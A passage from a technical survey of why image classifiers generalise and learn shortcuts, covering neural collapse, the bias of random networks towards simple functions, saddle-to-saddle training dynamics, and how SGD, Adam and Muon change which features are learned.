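$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_c u_c \Big\rVert^2 = K + K(K-1)\rho, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The squared length of a sum of $K$ unit vectors can't be negative, so the average cosine between pairs of them can't be lower than $-1/(K-1)$. The class directions reach this limit, so they are as far apart as $K$ directions can all be. The angle between any two classes is 120 degrees when there are three classes, about 96 degrees when there are ten, and almost exactly 90 degrees when there are a thousand.

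For the two classes of Waterbirds the cosine is −1, so their averages lie at opposite ends of a line. This is always true with two classes, because the midpoint between two averages lies on the line that joins them. The important part is that the images of each class gather at its end. Under complete collapse, images of albatrosses, puffins and mallards all have the same representation, and images of landbirds all share another.

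Training can favour merging the representations of a class even though the loss only measures how well the network predicts labels. Suppose that the final layer is fixed and that a penalty keeps the representations short. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the representation $h$, so the loss at the average of several representations of a class is never higher than the average of their losses. Replacing all the representations of a class with their average therefore can't raise the loss. It also lowers the penalty, because it reduces their mean squared length by exactly their variance.

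This argument treats the representations as free variables, but a real network has to compute them from images using shared weights. Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, reviews the theory and notes that proofs of this kind leave out how a network learns its features. More realistic models collapse only under certain conditions on their architecture and penalties.

In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) measured the pattern in fully connected networks with six hidden layers. They used a standard measure, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})/K$, where the dagger is the matrix version of division. It compares the spread within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the spread between class averages, $\Sigma_B$, and is zero when collapse is complete.

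| Training images | Before training | After 300 passes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.25 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.85 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 0.0013 |

By the end of training, the class the networks chose differed from the class with the nearest average for fewer than one training image in a thousand. The spread within classes also shrank from layer to layer, so the merging happens gradually through the network.

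### Does collapse explain generalisation?

Tight clusters would help on new images if those images landed in the clusters too. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, turned this into a bound. For two classes and a boundary through the origin, let $d_c$ be the distance from the average of class $c$ to the boundary, on the correct side, and $v_c$ the variance of the class around its average, both taken over the whole source and not just the training set. Then

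$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{class } c) \le \frac{1}{1 + d_c^2 / v_c}$$

They tested the idea on grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training set. To produce it, they trained a network on MNIST from starting weights eight times the usual size. When the network had just fitted the training digits, the test digits of each class were still widely scattered, and many were misclassified. After 100,000 steps, the training digits of each class had collapsed to a point, the test digits had drawn closer together, and test accuracy had reached 88%. Stronger weight decay made both the collapse and the rise in accuracy happen sooner. Their theory predicts the delay because the time needed for collapse is inversely proportional to the weight decay, while the time needed to fit the training labels doesn't depend on it.

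The same variance connects collapse with the information bottleneck. If we scale the representations to a length of at most one and add a little noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the superfluous information $I(X;Z \mid Y)$ is at most $v/(2\sigma^2)$ nats, where $v$ is the average variance within classes and a nat is about 1.44 bits. This limit is loose when the noise is small. With $v = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, it allows 72 superfluous bits per image.

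All of this depends on the variance over new images, whereas researchers usually measure collapse on the training set. Sakamoto and Sato prove that the two variances approach each other as the number of images per class grows, but the upper bound on their difference grows with the size of the network's weights. A network that memorises can therefore have tight training clusters and scattered test images. The argument above for merging doesn't depend on what the images show, so it applies equally to random labels.

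According to Alqithami's summary, Hong and Ling analysed shallow ReLU networks theoretically and found that a network can show collapse and still generalise poorly when the images carry a weak signal about the label and a lot of noise.

Good classification also doesn't require complete collapse. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio of each class's spread to the length of its average representation, which was about 0.00075 on MNIST and 0.33 on ImageNet. They also cite the original measurements of 2020, where the variance within classes was about a ten-thousandth of the variance between them on MNIST but exceeded it on a subset of ImageNet. They attribute the difference partly to the difficulty of the task. Other factors must matter too, because in the table above CIFAR-100 collapses more than MNIST despite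 having ten times as many classes and much more varied pictures. One of them is probably how thoroughly a network can fit its training set.

On ImageNet, the remaining spread is larger for the classes that the network gets wrong more often, which fits Sakamoto and Sato's bound. Collapse that extends to new images is plausibly part of why networks generalise, but collapse on the training set alone proves little about generalisation.

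### The details that disappear

Merging also makes the representation less useful for other purposes. The last layer of a completely collapsed Waterbirds network would give a puffin and a mallard the same numbers, so nobody could use it to tell them apart. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls such a network "too lossy" to preserve the information in the data, and notes that it loses what one would need to outline objects, fill in missing parts of an image or generate new images.

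Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, found a milder form of this trade-off in practice. Loss functions that produced greater separation between the ImageNet classes improved accuracy on ImageNet, but the resulting representations were less useful for other classification tasks. Details that are unnecessary for one set of labels may be needed for another, and the loss depends only on the labels used in training.

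### Collapse when the background predicts the label

A shortcut in the data can change how a network reaches collapse. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, studied datasets in which an unintended feature mostly matched the label. Their networks learned the shortcut early in training and formed a biased arrangement instead of the symmetric pattern of collapse. This arrangement was hard to undo later in training.

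A network trained on the Waterbirds dataset can still look well collapsed. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 eventually fitted every training image, even the 56 waterbirds on land. Further training could then draw those 56 images to the same point as the other waterbirds, if necessary by memorising details of each one. A measurement on the training set would then show a single tight cluster of waterbirds, even though the network did badly on new images from its worst group.

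Measuring new images from the same source is better but can still mislead. Suppose the waterbird point is at +1, the landbird point is at −1, and a network places new images by their background alone. Then 95% of the waterbirds land at +1 and 5% at −1, so their average is 0.9 and their variance is 0.19. The landbirds mirror this, so the variance within classes is about a quarter of the variance between them, which is tighter than on the ImageNet subset. Sakamoto and Sato's bound guarantees an error of at most 19%, and the actual error is only 5%, but the network places every waterbird on land exactly at the landbird point.

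Collapse shows that a network has merged the images of a class, but not which property it used to recognise them. If a network classifies birds by their background, incomplete collapse can be useful, because the last representation may still contain some information about the bird itself. Retraining only the final layer may then be enough to make the network use that information.

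## Why most settings of a network compute simple functions

Ordinary training tends to end up at short rules partly because networks are biased towards simple functions before training starts. If you set all the weights of a typical network at random, it will usually compute a simple function. The network can also compute complex functions, but only a tiny share of the possible settings produce them.

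Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. For a given architecture, the map takes each setting of the weights, $\theta$, to a function $f_\theta$, which is the network's complete list of answers to all possible inputs. Many settings can give the same function. The share of weight space that a function $f$ takes up is the probability $P(f)$ that random weights produce it. Training searches through weights, so a function with a large share should be easier to find than one that needs a precise setting.

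### Ten billion random networks

There are far too many possible functions on photographs to count, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used inputs of seven binary digits. A function gives a 0 or a 1 for each of the $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, so one can write it as a string of 128 binary digits, and there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, such functions. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and about 2,000 weights, enough to express almost all of these functions. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up.

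If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any of them twice would be about $10^{-19}$. In fact a few functions came up constantly. The probability of the function in place $r$ of the ranking was close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

so the most common function accounts for about 1% of all settings. If the formula holds for the whole ranking, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can confirm only the first eight or so.

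To measure complexity, they used a relative of the method behind zip files. The Lempel–Ziv algorithm cuts a string into words from left to right and ends each word as soon as it differs from everything before it. If a function copies the last of the seven digits, for example, its string is 010101…, and the algorithm cuts this into just three words: 0, 1, and the rest, which repeats what came before. With $N(x)$ for the number of words in a string $x$ of length $n$, and $\overline{x}$ for the same string backwards, the score is

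$$K_{LZ}(x) = \log_2 n \cdot \frac{N(x) + N(\overline{x})}{2}$$

Strings of only zeros or only ones get a score of $\log_2 n$, which is 7 here. The copying function scores 21, and a random string scores roughly 150. The score depends on the order of the inputs, but Valle Pérez and colleagues considered the effect negligible for simple orders such as numerical order. All the functions that came up often had low scores.

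Information theory offers an explanation. Someone who knows the architecture and how the weights are distributed can, in principle, work out $P(f)$ for every function and give shorter codewords to the more probable ones. A standard code spends about $\log_2 (1/P(f))$ bits on $f$, so a function that comes up once in a thousand draws has a description of about ten bits, plus a fixed number $c$ for describing the network itself. Its Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ can't be higher than that, which means that

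$$P(f) \le 2^{\,c - K(f)}$$

The inequality means that a very complex function can't be probable, but a simple function may still be rare. A network that made all functions equally likely would also satisfy it. With strings of only 128 digits, $c$ may also be as large as the complexities. The evidence for the bias therefore comes from the experiment rather than the inequality.

### From random weights to trained networks

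The 2018 experiment left open whether this bias makes trained networks generalise, because it could hardly vary the bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by using ten-layer networks with tanh units, whose bias towards simple functions weakens as the spread of the random weights, $\sigma_w$, increases. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. A learner that picks at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training inputs gets half the test inputs wrong on average. Networks that started from $\sigma_w = 1$ made significantly fewer errors on simple target functions than those that started from $\sigma_w = 8$, though both did poorly on very complex targets.

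In the networks with $\sigma_w = 8$, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This bias was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions with complexity $K$, which is roughly $2^K$. With $\sigma_w = 1$, each function has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, which cancels that growth and makes every level of complexity about equally likely. If the probability were $2^{-0.9K}$ instead, the total probability of the functions at each level would increase about 1,000-fold with every additional 100 bits of complexity.

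Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a prediction about training. With $S$ for the training set,

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

For a network that makes no training errors, $P(S \mid f)$ is 1 if $f$ fits every label and 0 if it doesn't. The training data therefore rule out some functions and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs fits a random training set of $m$ inputs with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With 64 training inputs, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits about one training set in 850. If probabilities fall as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is description length, the function can offset this disadvantage only if its description is about ten bits shorter than the correct function's.

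However, more data can't help when two rules both fit every training image, as in the version of Waterbirds where bird and background always match. The data doesn't eliminate either rule, so the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was before training.

Mingard and colleagues calculated how complex the learned functions should be and compared the result with 1,000 training runs for three targets and several training set sizes. The calculation captured the main trends for both values of $\sigma_w$. But it requires the correct function as an input, so it explains training results but can't predict them for an unsolved task.

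Training also differs from random sampling. When Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the weights of trained networks, the variance was about a tenth of what they had assumed in calculating their generalisation bounds, and using the measured value made the bounds much worse. They suggest that gradient descent may find better solutions than random sampling would. (It also tends to learn simple structure first, which is a separate source of simplicity bias.)

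### Activation function, weight scale and depth

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked at which parts of a network produce the bias towards simple functions. They took networks with two inputs and random weights, plotted each network's output over a square as a greyscale picture, and measured the average frequency of the waves that make up the picture. ReLU networks produced smooth pictures at every depth and weight scale. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, the pictures became far more intricate as the weights or the number of layers grew.

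The difference comes from the shape of the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so scaling up a layer's weights and biases stretches the function without changing its shape. Tanh is nearly a straight line over a small range of inputs and nearly a step over a large one. Larger weights therefore give sharper steps, which later layers can combine into finer patterns.

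Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made a network's functions simpler, while multiplying internal signals with one another made them more complex. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer, removed the effect of the weight scale. Layer width made no difference. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was "practically useless". Flexibility and gradient descent are therefore not enough for a network to generalise.

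The effect of depth varies between experiments. In the Boolean experiment, adding the first two hidden layers produced more complex functions, but further layers shifted the distribution back towards simple ones. Among Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks, those with more layers made more errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### When another activation function works better

If the activation function controls the simplicity bias, researchers can search for a better function for each task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues defined an activation function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with this function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data.

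For classifying images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers, the search brought almost no improvement over ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it ended at a slightly smoothed version that closely resembled GELU, an activation function already in wide use. On other tasks the learned functions did clearly better:

| Task | Result with learned activation functions |
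|---|---|
| Predicting an image's class number as a quantity | Clearly more accurate than ReLU |
| 16 datasets in table form | Closed the gap between ReLU networks and decision trees |
| Addition that wraps around at 27 | Learned about ten times faster than with ReLU |

The networks that did better on the first two tasks also computed more complex functions, which suggests that ReLU's bias toward simple functions had limited the ordinary networks' performance. In tabular data, a small change to the input, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, whereas similar images usually have the same label. ReLU may suit images partly because researchers developed their designs on image tasks.

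The search also changed which feature a network relied on. In one test, each picture joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 image, and either half predicted the label in training. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the CIFAR-10 half was informative. An activation function tuned by the search for the CIFAR-10 half made networks rely more on that half. However, Teney and colleagues had to know the intended feature beforehand, because the tuning required validation images in which only the CIFAR-10 half predicted the label. With long enough training, the networks still came to rely mainly on the digit, which was the simpler half.

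### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, might also favour simple functions. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a version of this for one family of networks. Suppose every weight is a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$, and measure the size of the weights by $\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p = \sum_i |\theta_i|^p$, where $p = 2$ corresponds to ordinary weight decay. Then, as the complexity of the function $f$ grows,

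$$\min_{\theta:\, f_\theta = f} \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one.

The proof works by counting the non-zero weights. A network with $N$ such weights can be described in about $N \log_2 N$ bits, because stating the position of each one takes about $\log_2 N$ bits. Conversely, the pattern of zero and non-zero weights can store a program at the same rate. The smallest network for a function of complexity $K$ therefore has about $K/\log_2 K$ non-zero weights, each as small as $\delta$ allows. Taken at face value, the formula gives about 9,600 non-zero weights for a function of 166,000 bits, the size of the table of random CIFAR-10 labels.

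The theorem requires a network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly with a growing memory, so that it can run any program, but standard image classifiers have a fixed number of layers. The theorem also concerns the smallest possible weights, which gradient descent may never reach.

It also does not explain the sampling experiments. Musat considered ever larger networks of this kind with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If that number stays finite, almost no network produces any output. It remains open whether random weights could still favour short programs when the number grows without limit.

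### Measures of simplicity can disagree

Researchers measure simplicity by Lempel–Ziv score, frequency, linearity, or sensitivity, which is how easily a small change in the input changes the output. Valle Pérez and colleagues and Teney and colleagues both found that these measures usually agree. They can disagree, though, as the table below shows for a few functions of seven digits, worked out by hand from the definitions. In the table, sensitivity is the share of single-digit changes that change the output, and a function counts as linear if one weighted sum and a threshold can compute it.

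| Function | Sensitivity | Lempel–Ziv score | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0% | 7 | yes |
| Copy the last digit | 14% | 21 | yes |
| Do the last two digits differ? | 29% | 28 | no |
| Are most of the digits 1? | 31% | 70 | yes |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 100% | 91 | no |
| Typical random function | about 50% | about 150 | no |

Checking whether the number of 1s is odd is simpler than a random function by Lempel–Ziv score, but no function is more sensitive. Ordinary networks are known to do poorly on this task, so in this case sensitivity better predicts what is simple for them. Linearity and the Lempel–Ziv score also differ on which is simpler, comparing two digits or taking a majority vote.

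Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, point out that a common test of simplicity can also mislead for image models. The test blends one image gradually into another and adds up the changes in the model's output. A low total may mean that the function is simple, or only that all its outputs are small. They instead blended the coarse and fine detail of images separately and divided the model's sensitivity to coarse detail by its sensitivity to fine detail. They tested this ratio on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and made its ReLU units gradually smoother to strengthen the simplicity bias. In a version with a 50-layer network, the older measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 while the new ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42. In a 101-layer version, the ratio dipped at one point but rose overall.

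The new ratio describes which details of a picture affect the output, while the frequency in the random-network experiments describes how often the output goes up and down as the input changes. Chang and colleagues also found that the best strength of the simplicity bias depends on the task. After further training, models with a stronger bias did better on out-of-distribution images, while models with a weaker one better withstood pixel changes designed to fool them. A stronger bias therefore doesn't always make a model more fragile when conditions change.

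### From seven digits to photographs

The exact calculations for networks with seven binary inputs don't scale up to image classifiers, so the evidence for images is less direct. Valle Pérez and colleagues gave 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to four-layer convolutional networks with random weights. More probable labellings tended to be simpler, as measured by how often a small change to an image would change its label. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. As in the Boolean experiment, larger starting weights led to more errors on new images.

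These results make it plausible that the bias helps image classifiers generalise, but they come from small training sets and mostly from simple networks. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They expect the features learned during training to help explain why deep networks do better than other methods on large datasets. The experiments also don't establish whether a bird's body or its background is simpler for a network, and we would need to know that to predict a shortcut.

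### Is this a universal prior?

Valle Pérez and colleagues suggested that networks may approximate universal induction, the theory that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It gives every possible program a starting probability that halves with each additional bit of length, and then keeps the programs that fit the data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, from the same group, were more careful in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), a preprint of the 2025 study. They left open whether the connections are "superficial or profound".

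Sterkenburg argues that the comparison with Solomonoff's prediction method adds little. The experiments show that some networks have a bias resembling that of one popular compression algorithm, and this bias is a particular assumption about the data, not a universal one. Calling the networks an approximation to Solomonoff's method doesn't help, because any practical prediction method counts as one under some choice of reference computer and limits on computation. In Sterkenburg's view, the useful question is which kinds of data suit this bias.

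The experiments on activation functions support this criticism. If networks had a universal prior, it would be hard to explain why replacing ReLU with tanh and enlarging the weights changes that prior so much, or why a bias that suits photographs works badly for tables. But the explanation of generalisation requires only that the functions a network favours include ones that fit the data at hand, and ReLU networks seem to meet that condition for image classification.

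## How training learns simple structure first

Networks have a simplicity bias before training, and gradient descent adds another. It learns the strongest patterns in the data first and more complicated ones later. This order matters because people stop training at some point, and because a feature learned early can keep the network from learning a later one.

### Two patterns in a linear network

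We can work out the order exactly for a network with two layers and no non-linear step. Its output for an input $x$ is $VUx$, where $U$ and $V$ are the two layers' weight matrices. A single layer could compute the same functions, but it would learn them differently.

Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the loss is the squared error. The correlations between inputs and outputs then split into separate patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. Let $s$ be the strength of a pattern in the data, and let $u$ and $v$ be the weights that the first and second layer give it. The network reproduces the pattern with strength $a = uv$, and the pattern contributes $\frac{1}{2}(s-uv)^2$ to the loss. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

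$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(s-uv), \qquad \tau\frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(s-uv)$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so progress is slow while both are small. If $u$ and $v$ start out equal, they stay equal, which means that $u^2 = v^2 = a$ and

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = (u^2+v^2)(s-a) = 2a\,(s-a)$$

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit. Its solution and the time to reach half strength are

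$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

Starting from $a_0 = 0.001$, a pattern with $s=1$ reaches half strength after about $3.5\tau$, and one with $s=0.5$ after about $6.2\tau$. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli published the exact solution in 2014, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives the derivation for whole matrices.

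Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait before each climb, but the climb from 10% to 90% of full strength still takes $2.2\tau/s$. This makes the stages easier to see. The table shows the same two patterns starting from $a_0 = 0.000001$.

| Time (in units of $\tau$) | Strong pattern (full strength 1) | Weak pattern (full strength 0.5) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.622 |
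| 7 | 0.546 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| 9 | 0.985 | 0.008 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.021 | 0.115 |
| 13 | 1.000 | 0.235 | 0.035 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.473 | 0.000 |

The loss hardly changes at first, drops steeply, levels off near 0.12 and then drops again. Stopping training at $9\tau$ would give a network that had learned nearly all of the strong pattern and less than 2% of the weak one.

These stages come from multiplying two layers. A single layer would follow $\tau\, da/dt = s - a$ and reach half strength on both patterns after $0.69\tau$.

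### From saddle to saddle

On each plateau, the network is close to a saddle, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. One saddle is at $u=v=0$, where increasing $u$ and $v$ together lowers the loss and moving them in opposite directions raises it. Another is where the network has fully learned the strong pattern but has not learned the weak one.

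*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extended this picture to non-linear networks. It proved that the points where a narrow network's gradient is zero also exist in wider networks. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its lowest possible loss, so its gradient is zero. If we add a second unit with the same incoming weights and split the first unit's outgoing weight between the two, the larger network computes the same function and its gradient is also zero. This point is usually a saddle, because two different units could fit the data better.

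They also proved that units with identical weights receive identical gradients and so stay identical. For ReLU units, proportional weights are enough. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long time.

Random starting weights are neither identical nor proportional, but Zhang and colleagues found two mechanisms that bring the network close to these arrangements. In linear networks, the strongest pattern grows fastest in every unit, so all the units align with it. In networks whose units depend on the square of their weights, a unit that starts slightly larger soon becomes much larger than the others. The simplest equation of this kind is $dv/dt = v^2$, whose solution is $v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) - t)$. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is still at 0.08 when the first reaches 1. The network then effectively has one unit, and it stalls near the best one-unit solution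 until another unit grows large.

In this account, a function is simple if the architecture can express it with few units:

| Architecture | What increases from stage to stage |
|---|---|
| Linear network | Rank, the number of separate patterns |
| ReLU network | Kinks, the places where the function's slope changes |
| Convolutional network | Convolutional kernels, the small sets of weights applied across the image |
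| Self-attention, the main component of transformers | Attention heads, units that combine information from different parts of the input |

The theory does not cover all of training. The results about saddles hold for deep networks, but Zhang and colleagues analysed the movement between saddles only for two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units, and relied on simulations for ReLU. Large random starting weights usually remove the stages, and tanh networks probably don't go through them in general. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof covering all of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

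Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that along the best escape direction from the first saddle, one pattern dominates the deeper layers. In layer $\ell$, this pattern is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as strong as any other, so by layer 16 it is at least twice as strong.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts for smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU. When $r$ layers start with small weights of size $\varepsilon$, the plateau lasts, up to constants, $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\Gamma$ if $r = 2$ and $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}/\Gamma$ if $r \geq 3$, where $\Gamma = \lVert \mathbb{E}[yx] \rVert$ is the length of the average of label times input. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factor multiplying $1/\Gamma$ is 4.6 for two such layers, 100 for three and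 10,000 for four.

Rawal and DeWeese also found an exception to learning in stages. If the network has a single output, it learns several features of the target together as it leaves the first saddle, in proportions fixed by the data. A two-class task such as Waterbirds effectively has a single output, because only the difference between the two scores counts. For such a task, the theory predicts that the network learns a mixture of background and bird rather than each in its own stage. The feature more strongly correlated with the label across the pixels has the larger share of the mixture.

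The calculation requires $\Gamma > 0$, and some rules with short descriptions don't meet this condition. One example is the rule that checks whether three particular digits of a long random binary string contain an odd number of 1s. No single digit is correlated with the answer, so the gradient gives almost no information about which digits matter. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, proved that a few units can represent such a rule once the digits are known, but that finding those digits can take a far more varied set of units or much more precise gradients. Gradient descent therefore favours patterns it can detect early, which may not be the ones with the shortest descriptions.

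### What image networks learn first

The observations on images are older than most of this theory. Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues found in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) that networks first learn an essentially linear classifier, whose predictions closely match those of the best linear classifier for the task. The networks improve on it only later, by using more complex features. Kalimeris and colleagues left open why this happens and which measure of complexity increases.

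Networks learn simple structure first partly because a smooth activation function is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights starts out almost linear. This explanation doesn't directly apply to ReLU, which bends at zero.

The linear network's training depends only on the correlations among the inputs and between inputs and outputs, so two datasets with the same correlations would train it in the same way. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed a similar principle for non-linear networks, which they called a distributional simplicity bias. Simple statistics, such as the average image of each class, determine what the network learns early in training, and more intricate statistics matter later.

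Later work supports this. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that early in training, networks did well on artificial data that shared only simple statistics with the real data, but later lost this ability. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found a related order in models trained on text. Rawal and DeWeese's result is narrower but more exact, because in their setting the data affect the length of the first plateau only through the average of the label times the input.

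For two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1, with inputs centred on zero, that average is half the difference between the classes' average images. In Waterbirds, averaging would blur much of the birds' detail, because they vary in shape and pose, but would preserve the colour difference between water and forest, which covers large areas. The background should therefore dominate at first. This fits the ResNet-50 result, where the network was hard to tell from the background rule after one pass. But that network started from weights already trained on other photographs, so the theory, which assumes small random starting weights, doesn't strictly apply to it.

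Another early result concerns frequency. Rahaman and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that networks fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. The usual explanation comes from extremely wide networks whose weights barely move during training. For the squared loss, each component of the error then shrinks at its own constant rate:

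$$r_k(t) = r_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k t}$$

A component whose rate $\lambda_k$ is a tenth as large takes ten times as long to shrink by the same factor. In common architectures, the rates are highest for simple, smooth components, so these shrink first, without saddles or plateaus. A network can therefore be learning simple structure first even when its loss curve is smooth.

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied the order inside a full-size image classifier. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 passes and extracted 10,000 features from its last representation, each a number that the network computes for an image. They scored the complexity of a feature $z$ by how late in the network it becomes easy to read off:

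$$K(z) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_\ell(z)$$

Here $I_\ell(z)$ measures how well a linear formula can predict the feature from the output of layer $\ell$. Detectors of colours, lines and blurred backgrounds had low complexity scores, while detectors of ears, whiskers and insect legs had high ones. Fel and colleagues then measured how early in training a linear formula could recover each feature from the last representation. More complex features tended to appear later (correlation about 0.5).

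Some of that correlation may be built in, because a linear formula can often compute a colour from the pixels, and probably also from the activations of a network that has barely begun to train. The finding is still useful because it covers thousands of features in an ordinary network, whereas most of the theory concerns small networks.

When Fel and colleagues extracted features separately after each pass, average complexity rose quickly and then levelled off, but the complexity of the most important 1% fell. (A feature's importance is its average contribution to the class scores.) "Simple first" doesn't predict this fall. The important features had become accessible at earlier layers, a change the researchers compare to sedimentation. After the first pass, important features weren't especially simple, but by the end of training the network relied mainly on simple ones.

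A network may thus learn simple features early and also find ways to compute the features it uses most with less work. But the evidence comes from a single network, and the score relies on the assumption that each layer makes features as easy as possible to read off linearly. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails early in training, so some of the apparent simplification may come from layers becoming easier to read.

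### How the optimiser changes the order

The linear calculation assumes plain gradient descent, which moves fastest where the gradient is largest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches, largely shares this tendency. Two popular alternatives, Adam and Muon, reduce it. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as the others. Muon treats a layer's update as a matrix, splits it into separate patterns and gives them all the same strength.

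Dragutinović and colleagues worked out what a simplified Muon does in the two-layer linear network. When training starts from almost zero, and with time in suitable units, a pattern grows as

$$a(t) = \min(t^2,\, s)$$

All patterns grow together until each reaches its full strength, so the weak pattern with $s = 0.5$ gets there at $t = 0.71$, before the strong one at $t = 1$. Under gradient descent, the strong pattern reaches its full strength first.

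In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with Adam relied less on shortcuts than those trained with SGD. In one test, they marked images of the digit 0 with a red patch and images of 1 and 2 with a green patch, then swapped the colours in the test images. The SGD network's predictions matched a linear classifier's on 95.5% of test images, and the Adam network's matched on 84%. In another test, each picture joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle always determined the label, while the digit matched it in 95% of the training images.

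| Accuracy (%) | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with swapped colour patches | 66.6 | 86.0 |
| Digit and vehicle, worst group | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Same, with the digit blacked out | 1.7 | 20.6 |
| Same as the second row, after retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 71.0 | 84.7 |

Adam also had the higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. But its worst-group accuracy of 14.2% on the images with digits and vehicles is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the Adam network still relied heavily on the digit. The last row shows that both networks had learned a good deal about the vehicles but made little use of it.

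Dragutinović and colleagues showed that the advantage can reverse. They added a single bright pixel to MNIST images, at a position that revealed the digit, and trained a small convolutional network. With the pixel at its standard brightness, the network trained with SGD relied more on the digit's shape, while the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. Both networks contained both features, since a linear classifier could read either one from the last hidden layer. Once the pixel was bright enough, Muon did better than SGD. Adam also did worse than SGD when the pixel was faint.

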